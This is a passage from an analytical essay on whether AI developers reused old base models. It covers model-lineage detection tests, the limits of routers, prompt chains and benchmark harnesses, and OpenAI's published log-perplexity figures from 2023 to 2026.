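| Zhang and colleagues | Token probabilities | 160, plus calibration | 87.8% detected at 1% false positives |
| Hu and colleagues | Weights | 300 with probabilities, 30,000 with text only | 87–97% of post-trained descendants detected, at most 1.5% false positives |
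| Qiu and colleagues | Text only | 15,000 to 100,000 | All ancestors found in 96% of trials with two ancestors among 50 candidates |

### Testing closed models

An outsider can't use LLMPrint or the training-order test to check whether GPT-5.2 descends from GPT-4o, because the public has neither GPT-4o's weights nor the order of its training data. The same is true of closed models from Anthropic and Google. Stemma might be possible where a company's API returns some token probabilities, since it needs them only for the four answer letters. According to Hu and colleagues, services such as ChatGPT return the top 20. The older model also has to be available to query, and companies withdraw old models from their APIs, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

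Qiu and colleagues' method needs only text from both models, so it is the easiest for an outsider to run, but it is likely to be unreliable when one company has pretrained two models on similar data. One of its two versions measures distance by comparing next-token predictions. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that these predictions matched more closely between two Pythia models that the same developer had trained separately on nearly the same text (0.80) than between one of those models and its own fine-tuned descendant (0.77). An earlier test based on the same comparison would have wrongly classified the separate models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

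Stemma may be better at telling a company's new base from its old one. Of its 672 unrelated pairs, 96 paired Qwen models from different training runs, and the threshold allowed at most six false positives in total. Even if all six had been Qwen pairs, the false positive rate for Qwen pairs would have been about 6 percent. But the models in those pairs also differed in size, and a company's old and new bases could be more alike than they were.

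How strongly a positive result supports a shared base depends heavily on the false positive rate. At Stemma's published error rates, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.878 / 0.01, or about 88, in favour of a shared base. This is far stronger evidence than any cut-off date or price. If similar training data raised the false positive rate to 30 percent, the ratio would fall to about 3, only slightly better than an unsourced claim from a well-informed analyst.

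Heavy continued training can also improve an old base so much that calling it old is misleading. After an OLMo model had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of its first pass through its data, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴. The test correctly showed that the later model had inherited the earlier one's weights, but this does not prove a training lull, because the later model had been through trillions more tokens of pretraining.

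Continued training can also hide the fact that two models share a base. The descendants LLMPrint missed had mostly drifted a long way from their base, and some Mistral variants had lost about 20 percent on standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues attribute the misses more to the damage in these models than to the test. That is reasonable for their purposes, but months of reinforcement learning could move a model as far from its base while improving it, and their results don't show how often LLMPrint would miss such a model.

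Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), can make models with separate bases look alike. Zhang and colleagues included distilled models in their benchmark but grouped each with the student's base. Several of the students' names suggest their teachers were DeepSeek models, yet the benchmark contains no DeepSeek model, so Stemma's error rates don't cover mistaking a student for a descendant of its teacher. Even the training-order test has no guarantee here, because a student trained on the source's output is not statistically independent of the source's training run. A tiny p-value could therefore be correct without meaning that the two models share any weights. This matters for judging a lull because a company may well use its old model to write training data for its new one.

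Today's tests are much better suited to checking whether a product is built on a particular open model. The tester can download the open model to get its weights and token probabilities, then query the product through its API. Some open developers have also published the order of their training data. A provider can try to evade detection, but Hu and colleagues found that this worked reliably only when the provider knew the exact prompts. Zhang and colleagues still advise against accusing anyone based on their test alone.

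Outsiders mostly can't use these tests to find out whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has pretrained again. The companies could make it possible by disclosing the order of just part of their training data, such as the Wikipedia articles, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest. If OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, testing GPT-5.2 on 64 million tokens would cost about $1,200 at GPT-5.2's launch prices, assuming it answered without first writing reasoning tokens. A false order would make any two models look independent, so an outsider should first run the test on GPT-4o itself, where a true order ought to produce a clear correlation.

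## How routers and prompt chains make new products from an existing model

A new product that uses an old base model may still beat its predecessor, and the software around the model could account for some or all of the improvement. Routers and orchestration layers don't change the model's weights, so the gains they bring aren't evidence of progress in training. Those gains have limits, which an outsider can often work out and use to check whether software alone could explain a better score.

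### A router's rule and its ceiling

A router has to choose a model before any model has answered. *R2-Router* (2026) expresses the ideal choice as the one that maximises

(1 − λ)Q − λC

Here Q is the quality of the answer, C is its cost, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much cost matters. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the simpler form Q − wC, where w is the weight on cost. The formula describes a perfect router, because a real one has to predict Q.

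Suppose a fast model has an 80 percent chance of answering a request correctly and costs $0.01, while a reasoning model has a 95 percent chance and costs $0.10. If the company sets w, the weight on cost, at 1, the fast model scores 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 and the reasoning model scores 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the router picks the reasoning model. If the company raises w to 2, the fast model scores 0.78 and the reasoning model 0.75, so the router picks the fast model. The product's chance of answering correctly falls from 95 to 80 percent, although neither model has changed.

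Ignoring cost, a router's highest possible score is the share of tasks that at least one of its models can solve. For example, model A might solve 70 percent of a set of tasks and model B 60 percent, with 50 percent solved by both. Then only A can solve 20 percent, only B can solve 10 percent, and neither can solve the remaining 20 percent. A perfect router would score 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 percent, ten points more than A alone.

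A real router sometimes sends A a task that only B can solve, and sometimes does the reverse. If it sends B a share h of the tasks only B can solve and a share f of the tasks only A can solve, its score in percent is 70 + 10h − 20f. With h at 0.6 and f at 0.2, the score is 72. Choosing by coin toss gives 65, which is worse than the 70 from always using A. The router beats A alone only if h is more than twice f.

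A router can't solve the 20 percent of tasks that neither model solves. If a new product solves many tasks that none of its supposed component models could, routing doesn't explain the improvement.

### How close real routers come

In practice, routers fall far short of the ceiling. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores:

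| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| Always the best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router tested | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, picked with hindsight | 73.1 |
| Perfect router | 91.6 |

The best router gained 3.9 points over the best single model, about a sixth of what a perfect router would have gained. RouterDC scored 61.3, which was lower than using the best single model for everything. *LLMRouterBench* also found that several recent methods, including widely deployed commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

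This may be because routers learn which model is stronger in a subject but not which questions that model will get wrong. If so, the best router should score about as well as picking the best model for each dataset, and it scores only slightly lower. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 21 methods and five benchmarks. More training data, larger text encoders and fuller training raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 percentage points across eight routers. The paper suggests this is because a router receives only the question, while some difficulties appear only once a model starts working on it. A router given a partial answer might do better, but generating that answer would cost money.

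The ceiling may be too high. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that earlier estimates suffer from the "optimizer's curse", the bias that comes from picking the best of several noisy results. Suppose two models guess randomly on yes/no questions and a researcher records one answer from each. At least one will be right 75 percent of the time, so a router that picks with hindsight scores 75 percent. No router could expect to beat 50 percent on new attempts. With 33 models there are many more lucky guesses to pick from, so part of the gap between 71.9 and 91.6 is probably luck that no router could predict.

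The same caution applies to a more hopeful result in *R2-Router*. A perfect router that could choose both the model and the length of its answer reached a peak quality of 0.98, compared with 0.90 on an older dataset with one answer per model. Some of that difference may be real, since a longer answer often helps on a hard question, but the router also had more recorded answers to choose from.

The gain of about four points is the useful figure for judging a new product. If a product beats the developer's best earlier model by 20 or 30 points on the same test, a router is very unlikely to be the main reason.

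### GPT-5's router, from launch to retirement

At launch, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system" that combined the best of the company's earlier models. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI kept training the router that did the switching on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. Users who reached their limit got a mini version of each model. The system saved OpenAI money and introduced many people to reasoning models. According to SemiAnalysis, more than 99 percent of free users had never used one before.

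GPT-5's router failed on its first day. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the "autoswitcher" was out of action for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some early verdicts on GPT-5 therefore reflected the router failure, and OpenAI could improve the product the next day without any further training.

The router probably helped users when it worked. Willison (2025) also quotes Altman's figures for daily use of reasoning models, which rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent of free users and from 7 to 24 percent of Plus subscribers. Some of these users may have chosen a reasoning model by hand. Either way, many people got better answers because they were now using a kind of model that OpenAI had been selling for months.

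OpenAI phased out the router over the following year. Soon after launch, it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record the later steps. On 11 December 2025, the day GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and the low-priced Go plan, saying it wanted to "maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* notes that this left hundreds of millions of people with the fastest and cheapest model in the series by default. In March 2026 OpenAI made automatic switching optional for paying users, and on 14 September it retired the feature for the Plus and Pro plans, except for safety purposes.

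GPT-5's router was mainly a way of distributing existing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra while it was withdrawing the router, so the router can't explain why those models improved. This is evidence against the University of Edinburgh essay's view that the router was GPT-5's main innovation.

### Prompt chains and repeated tries

An orchestration layer can do more than a router because it can call a model many times on one request. The simplest version is prompt chaining, in which a program splits a task into steps and puts the output of each call into the next prompt. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each of five steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chain succeeds 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). If a second call checks each step, catches 80 percent of the errors and triggers one retry for each error it catches, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 +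 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. The chain then succeeds 94 percent of the time, so the product fails about a quarter as often with the same model weights.

Repeated sampling can produce even larger gains. Suppose a model solves a problem 30 percent of the time and gets ten independent tries. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so at least one succeeds about 97 percent of the time. With a perfect checker that stops at the first right answer, the system uses only 3.2 tries on average.

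Without a checker, the user has ten answers, about three of them right, and no way to tell which ones. Some tasks have good checkers, such as test suites for code and proof software for formal proofs. For most questions, the layer has to use a model to judge whether an answer looks right, and models make mistakes in judging too.

How much an imperfect checker costs is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a try is right, s the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and e the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system returns the first answer the checker accepts, that answer is right with probability

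ps / (ps + (1 − p)e)

With p at 0.3, s at 0.9 and e at 0.1, the accepted answer is right 79 percent of the time. If the checker accepts wrong answers 30 percent of the time, that falls to 56 percent. The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula, so allowing a hundred tries instead of ten makes almost no difference. Accepted answers are least reliable on hard problems. If the model is right only 5 percent of the time, the accepted answer is right 32 percent of the time, even with the better checker.

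Voting is an alternative that needs no checker. The system samples many answers and returns the most common one, a method known as self-consistency. It works when right answers agree and wrong answers are scattered. Voting reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often, so it can also make results worse. On yes/no questions, a majority vote over eleven independent answers raises an accuracy of 60 percent to 75 percent, but lowers an accuracy of 30 percent to 8 percent.

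The least realistic assumption in all these calculations is that tries are independent. A model with an average success rate of 30 percent might always solve a fifth of the tasks, solve another fifth half the time, and never solve the rest. Ten tries would then solve 40 percent of the tasks, even with a perfect checker, instead of the 97 percent calculated by assuming independence. The model's average score alone would not reveal this difference.

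Companies already sell extra computation on an existing model as a separately named product. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that o3-pro, released in June 2025, uses the same underlying model as o3 and thinks for longer. OpenAI also scored o3-pro on a measure that counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that is right 70 percent of the time passes 24 percent of such tests, and one that is right 90 percent of the time passes 66 percent, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a much larger one. OpenAI's notes from October 2026 say that the Pro option in ChatGPT still runs on GPT-6 Astra and can now have several agents work on parts of a task in parallel.

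### Two measured systems

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one of the best-documented published systems, which an independent researcher built from AI companies' models. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

Land's system produced up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle, of which 21 came from GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some prompts presented the puzzle as text or as an image, and others asked for a program that would solve it. Three more GPT-5.2 calls then judged the candidates, each reading all their reasoning together and picking two answers. On puzzles that Land could not see, the system scored 72.9 percent at $38.99 per task, according to results announced on 3 February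 2026. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 20 points lower, at 52.9 percent, and cost $1.90 per task, about a twentieth as much.

Failed API calls inflated the cost figure. On the public puzzles, the system cost $19.69 per task and scored 76.1 percent, but 84 percent of its calls to GPT-5.2 failed. Land suspects that failures were at least as common in the official run, which also lacked some of the coding tools.

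In the public run, at least one candidate was right on 144 of 167 test grids, or 86 percent, and the final system solved 128. Land calculated that the judges added seven solved grids compared with a majority vote, and that letting them combine parts of several candidates added one more. Voting alone would therefore have solved about 120, or 72 percent. Most of the improvement over a single model came from producing many varied candidates and counting votes. The judges added less, though they accounted for only 13 percent of the total cost.

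Shared mistakes limited both stages. If each candidate had even a 20 percent chance on every grid, independently of the others, all 29 would fail on about one grid in 650. In fact, no candidate was right on 23 of the 167, including the one that the judges solved by combining answers. On another 17, at least one candidate was right but the judges didn't choose its answer, often because most candidates had made the same simplifying assumption. The judges did sometimes reject popular wrong answers. In one case, they picked the only correct candidate even though 12 others agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another.

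Variety seems to have helped more than extra computation on one model. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent at $15.72 per task, only 1.3 points more than GPT-5.2 for eight times the cost. Land also found that results got worse when the model revised its own answers, because the candidate answers became too similar.

Even a careful author can mistake the score of a model with added software for the score of the model alone. Land's abstract lists Gemini 3 Pro, at 54.0 percent, among the best "standalone" models, but the leaderboard reproduced in the same paper credits that score to Poetiq, a separate company, for a version with refinement software. Anyone who used the score to measure Google's progress in training would have overestimated what Gemini 3 Pro could do alone.

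Google's own system is harder to analyze part by part. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a workspace, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that pursues several lines of investigation in parallel and puts each through rounds of review. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the system solved 23 of 48 (48 percent), compared with 19 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The score is trustworthy because Epoch AI entered the problems itself and the developers could not see them. The system solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but failed two that others had solved.

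That is an impressive gain from one base model, but its size isn't mysterious. With a perfect checker, three independent tries at 19 percent would give 1 − 0.81³, or 47 percent. Gemini's tries are surely not independent, and no perfect checker exists for research mathematics, so the reviews must have helped. Still, the comparison changes the parallel branches, the reviews, the tools and the amount of computation at once. It shows that the whole package helps, but not which part did, or how much Gemini 3.1 Pro would have gained from using the same computation for plain repeated tries.

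### One model, two harnesses

A layer around a model can change its score without voting on answers or checking them. ARC-AGI-3 is a later benchmark from ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-2. It consists of small games whose rules the model has to discover by playing, and scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, which looked strange for models that could do advanced mathematics.

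OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises old material when the history gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while using a sixth of the output tokens.

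ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, among others (costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

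| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The usual comparison, 62.7 against 99.9, uses the best score from each harness, and those two scores come from different reasoning effort settings. When the effort is the same, the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at max, 45 at high and about 80 at low. No single figure describes the harness's contribution, because it depends on the reasoning effort.

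Unlike Land's layer, this one made the runs cheaper, by a third at max effort, so extra spending can't explain the higher score. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning between turns, so I think it's more accurate to say that the Standard harness holds Astra back than that the Provider Adapter helps it. The Standard harness is still useful because it lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under identical conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general system should succeed under those conditions.

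People can easily mistake a gain from a new harness for a gain from the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. It suggests a gain of 92 points between the two models, but the gain was 55 when both used the Standard harness.

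### Separating the layer from the model

To find out how much of an improvement comes from the model, a tester has to keep everything else the same. The following procedure works for any product whose underlying model is available through an API:

1. **Fix the model.** Use a named version at a stated reasoning setting, and record the date. Providers can change a product without announcing a new model. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and by accident also shortened the Extended setting, which it restored on 4 February. A test run that month would have found a weaker product with the same name.
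2. **Run the old and new models in the same plain harness.** The difference is the model's contribution under those conditions.
3. **Run the old model inside the new layer.** The difference from its plain score is the layer's contribution.
4. **Match the budget.** Give the old model as much money as the layered system used, and spend it in the simplest way, on repeated tries and a vote. If the layered system still wins, its design is adding something beyond the extra computation.
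5. **Change one component at a time.** Switch off the judge but keep the candidates, or keep the judge and remove the tools.

The second and third steps produce three scores, one for each model in the plain harness and one for the old model in the new layer. Testing the new model in the new layer gives a fourth score, which shows whether the two gains add together or depend on each other.

Published results include three of these four scores for ARC-AGI-3. At max effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 98.6 in the Provider Adapter, and Sol scored 7.8 in the Standard harness. The missing score is Sol's on the same hidden games with its reasoning kept. The nearest substitute is its 38.3 percent on the public games, which is probably too high, because Sol also did better on those games in the official harness. Even so, the new model raised scores more than the new harness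 did. Changing from Sol to Astra added 55 points in the Standard harness and about 60 in the Provider Adapter, while changing the harness added about 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra.

Few published tests follow the whole procedure. OpenAI reports one combined result for two settings in its Sol experiment, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. It also set the history limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, though it argues that the two are nearly equal for this game. Land's stated reason for not testing every part separately is that each full run cost about $2,400. The cheaper alternative was to save all the candidates from one run and calculate afterwards what voting would have chosen. This method can test the judges, but not tools or prompts, because those change the candidates.

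A fixed harness can also make an improving model look as if it has plateaued, if the developer trained the model to rely on a feature that the test switches off. GPT-5.5's score of 0.4 percent may be an example. The best protection is to report results from both setups, as ARC Prize now does, and to compare models only within the same setup. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

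### Whether a layer's gain is real progress

Defenders of these products can reply that users care about the answer and have no reason to care which part of the system produced it. OpenAI argues something similar when it recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. I find this convincing as far as usefulness goes. If a company adds a checker and its product makes half as many mistakes, the product is better. But usefulness also depends on price, and the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard lists a panel of humans at 100 percent for $17 per task, less than half the cost of Land's system in the official run.

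Developers can also train the next model to reproduce the gains from a layer. A developer could run a model ten times on each of many problems, keep the answers a checker accepts, and train on those, so that the next model succeeds more often on its first try. Adding the same layer to the new model might then improve results further. If this works, developers can use a layer to produce training data as well as to sell an old model.

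By the same sums, a developer using the better of the two checkers would be training on accepted answers of which about a fifth were still wrong. The model would mostly learn nothing from problems that no candidate solves, which made up about 14 percent of Land's public test. So the method should work best where checking is easy and reliable, such as in code and formal mathematics.

There is little direct evidence that companies have trained a layer's gains into a later model, but two cases are consistent with it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI planned from the start to merge the abilities behind GPT-5's router into a single model. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, could already do some extra reasoning on harder questions on its own, which had been part of the router's job. In the second case, Land reports that models released after mid-December 2025 had narrowed the gap to the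 layered system at a fraction of its cost, and expects the advantage of any fixed layer to keep shrinking. Neither case shows how the developers trained those models, and better pretraining could also have narrowed the gap Land measured.

Adding a router or prompt chain to a frozen model can produce one large gain, and improving that router or chain can add a little more, until the system reaches the limit of what the model ever gets right. If a developer's scores keep rising for years in the same harness at the same budget, the developer must be changing the model's weights, even if it has not trained a new base model.

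## Checking the method against OpenAI's published figures, 2023 to 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its base models predict text, from GPT-3.5 to a model it had not released. Outsiders had spent three years guessing at these figures and can now use them to check whether the base models stopped improving and, if so, whether capability levelled off at the same time.

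### What log-perplexity measures

Log-perplexity averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability a base model gave to each correct token. In Raschka's example, the model reads "I really like", and the probability that counts is the one it gives to "chocolate". In symbols:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct i-th token. Suppose a test has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the log-perplexity is their average, 1.03.

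Raising e to the power of −L turns the score back into a probability, here 0.36, which is the geometric mean of the three probabilities. It is lower than their ordinary average of 0.5 because the logarithm penalises the model heavily for the one token it gave a low probability. By the same conversion, a log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.40, and 0.76 means about 0.47.

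The difference compounds with each token. Over 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the true text about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does. Pachocki thinks of pretraining as building a compressor. Used this way, the better model could store the same code in 16 percent less space.

Log-perplexity doesn't reflect post-training or reasoning, so it is a poor measure of the capability a user gets but a very good way to tell whether the base model has changed.

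### The published series

OpenAI tested every model on the same data, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. These are the most reliable points:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | About 0.99 | 0.37 |
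| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 0.91 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Little changed from GPT-4 | About 0.40 |
| OpenAI's best models by November 2026 | Below 0.80 | Above 0.45 |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 0.47 |

The entry for GPT-5.2 follows Mowshowitz. In his reading, the chart shows renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. He puts GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 close together and sees a very large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

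Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, plotted the models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take less than one at the later rate.

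The earlier rate is an average over two very different periods. A fall of 0.022 a year totals 0.07 to 0.09 from 2022 to February 2026, depending on when in 2022 the line starts. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. So nearly all the improvement that the first line shows had happened by March 2023, and OpenAI's main series of models then barely improved for almost three years.

This makes the lull look worse than METR's slope suggests, but it also makes 2026 look less unusual. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, so the step to GPT-4 took at most about 14 months, a rate of at least 0.066 a year. The rate since February 2026 is at most about two and a half times that. The 2026 rate is also based on a handful of models released within a few months, so one or two more could change it considerably.

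### The lull was largely real, and capability kept rising

Over the same period, OpenAI's models improved greatly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives ECI scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5, which came out four months before GPT-5.2. By Naam's rule of thumb, a gain of 24 points corresponds to nearly five doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of about 28. This is close to the 27-fold increase Obsolete reported from METR's measurements. Meanwhile, the probability the base model gave to the correct token stayed at about 0.40.

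Progress in frontier capability even sped up during the flat stretch. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. Anyone who had seen OpenAI's loss figures at the time and used them to predict capability would have wrongly expected a slowdown.

According to Pachocki, a base model that hardly improved could support so much progress because GPT-4 could already make productive use of written-out reasoning. OpenAI saw this and set out to strengthen it, which led to its reasoning models. If he is right, the 2023 base model had abilities that took the company years to draw out.

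Evidence from other benchmarks fits that account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of progress across the industry and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, where scores kept rising at their old rate. This test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task. Epoch AI also warns that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer reasoning within the same few months, so we can't tell from the timing how much each one contributed.

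GPT-4.5 is the main reason to call the lull only "largely" real. It was a better base model than GPT-4, and OpenAI sold it in the middle of the flat stretch, so strictly speaking, it interrupted the lull. But GPT-4.5 also supports the view that in early 2025, teaching a model to reason helped more than giving it a larger base. OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.5 might do worse than o1 and o3-mini, which had reasoning training.

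The first premise of the argument for a plateau therefore holds up fairly well. But OpenAI kept finding ways to improve an old base for at least two and a half years, which contradicts the third premise, that a developer soon runs out of them. Nobody knows how much longer OpenAI could have continued, because it moved to better bases in 2026. The figures don't rule out the possibility that progress would have stalled that year without them.

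Reading the recent steep fall in the loss curve as proof that capability has sped up sevenfold is much the same mistake as reading the earlier flat stretch as a plateau. The curve steepened sharply in February 2026, but nostalgebraist finds only one acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores, in 2024, and roughly steady progress since. If the sevenfold change in the loss curve produced a similar change in capability, it has not appeared in the public scores. Gains from reasoning training may have been shrinking just as pretraining improved, which would have kept total progress steady. Or OpenAI's strongest models may be missing from the public data.

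Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't predict which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. He expects more "transformative" capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

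### How the December 2025 estimate did

In December 2025, an observer using only outside signs could have been about 70 percent confident that no model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was built on a clearly better base model than GPT-4o. OpenAI's figures support this, because the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a range that includes GPT-4o.

One correct answer at 70 percent is weak evidence for the method, and the estimate was reconstructed afterward. Inferences that people published in 2025 are better evidence. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT 5 and 2025 so far* judged that GPT-5 probably did not have a substantially better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. In September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI had put its effort into post-training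 a smaller model. SemiAnalysis made its claim about OpenAI's training runs two months later. All three support the same conclusion as the loss figures.

The same Epoch AI article treated GPT-5's low training compute as an exception that GPT-6 would probably not repeat. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss figures in 2026 fits that forecast, since it is what one would expect if OpenAI had gone back to larger runs. The figures don't show how much compute any model used, however, so they can't confirm the forecast directly.

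The most misleading sign was the eleven-month jump in GPT-5.2's knowledge cut-off. OpenAI had clearly trained GPT-5.2 on newer text, and may have pretrained it from scratch, yet the model predicted the company's code only about as well as GPT-4 had. Even a likelihood ratio of 0.5 gave the cut-off too much weight. The 40 percent price rise for GPT-5.2 would have misled an observer in the same direction.

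The loss figures don't show whether a company reused an old base or trained a new one and got no improvement. Both count as a training lull, but in the second case the company spends the money and gets little for it.

### Could the curve be an artefact?

The measurement artefact that Toby Ord suspects could have arisen in several ways, and they don't all threaten the same part of the curve.

#### The tokenizer

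Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for GPT-4o's switch to a larger tokenizer vocabulary. The switch matters because log-perplexity is an average per token, and a larger vocabulary tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict.

Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens in the old vocabulary and 950 in the new one. GPT-4's total loss on it is 1,000 × 0.91 = 910. A newer model that predicted the file equally well would have the same total loss over 950 tokens, so it would score 0.96, which looks worse. A newer model that scored 0.91 would have improved by 5 percent, equivalent to about 0.86 in the old vocabulary. The chart would show no change from GPT-4, even though that improvement is more than half the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

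So an uncorrected change of tokenizer could hide a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which share a vocabulary. It is also unlikely to explain the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 in 2026. Without better prediction, that fall would require a new tokenizer that split the same code into 20 percent more tokens, and a larger vocabulary does the opposite. OpenAI could settle the question by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters in the test, which is the same for every tokenizer.

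#### The size of the test

Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the test had 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error would be 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the true error would be larger, perhaps 0.02.

An error of 0.02 can't account for a fall of 0.15. But it is about as large as a year's fall under the earlier trend, so it could easily change the 0.022 in METR's fit, and with it the claim that loss now falls seven times as fast. Every model took the same test, though, so any unusually hard files are hard for all of them, and much of the error cancels in comparisons between models.

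#### The choice of code

OpenAI reported results on its own code because it relies on them most to judge its pretraining. Private code is a good test because public text may already be in a model's training data, in which case the test measures memory. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on how OpenAI made that model, quotes a speaker who calls the internal codebase "a very good held out". The speaker also repeats a staff joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

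If researchers spend years keeping whatever lowers one number, they will end up with models that suit the test, and the number may improve faster than the models do in general. OpenAI could also lower its loss on code by putting more code in the training data. Raschka mentions the share of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. If that share rose from 2026 onwards, the recent fall in loss would overstate how much the models improved in general.

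The same bias makes the flat stretch more convincing, though. Coding was becoming a major use of OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025, so the company had a strong commercial reason to train on more code. Doing so should have reduced the loss on this test, but the loss barely moved.

OpenAI's Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data makes code prediction a poor measure of their general capability. Results on ordinary prose for all the models since GPT-3.5 would show whether the break in 2026 is general or specific to code.

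#### A leak into the training data

A leak of test data into the training data is the artefact that could best explain a sudden fall. If OpenAI began training on its own code in 2026, or on records of coding agents working inside that code, its newer models' training data would include parts of the test or very similar text. The speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5* warns that when held-out data is too similar to training data, better memorization can be mistaken for greater intelligence.

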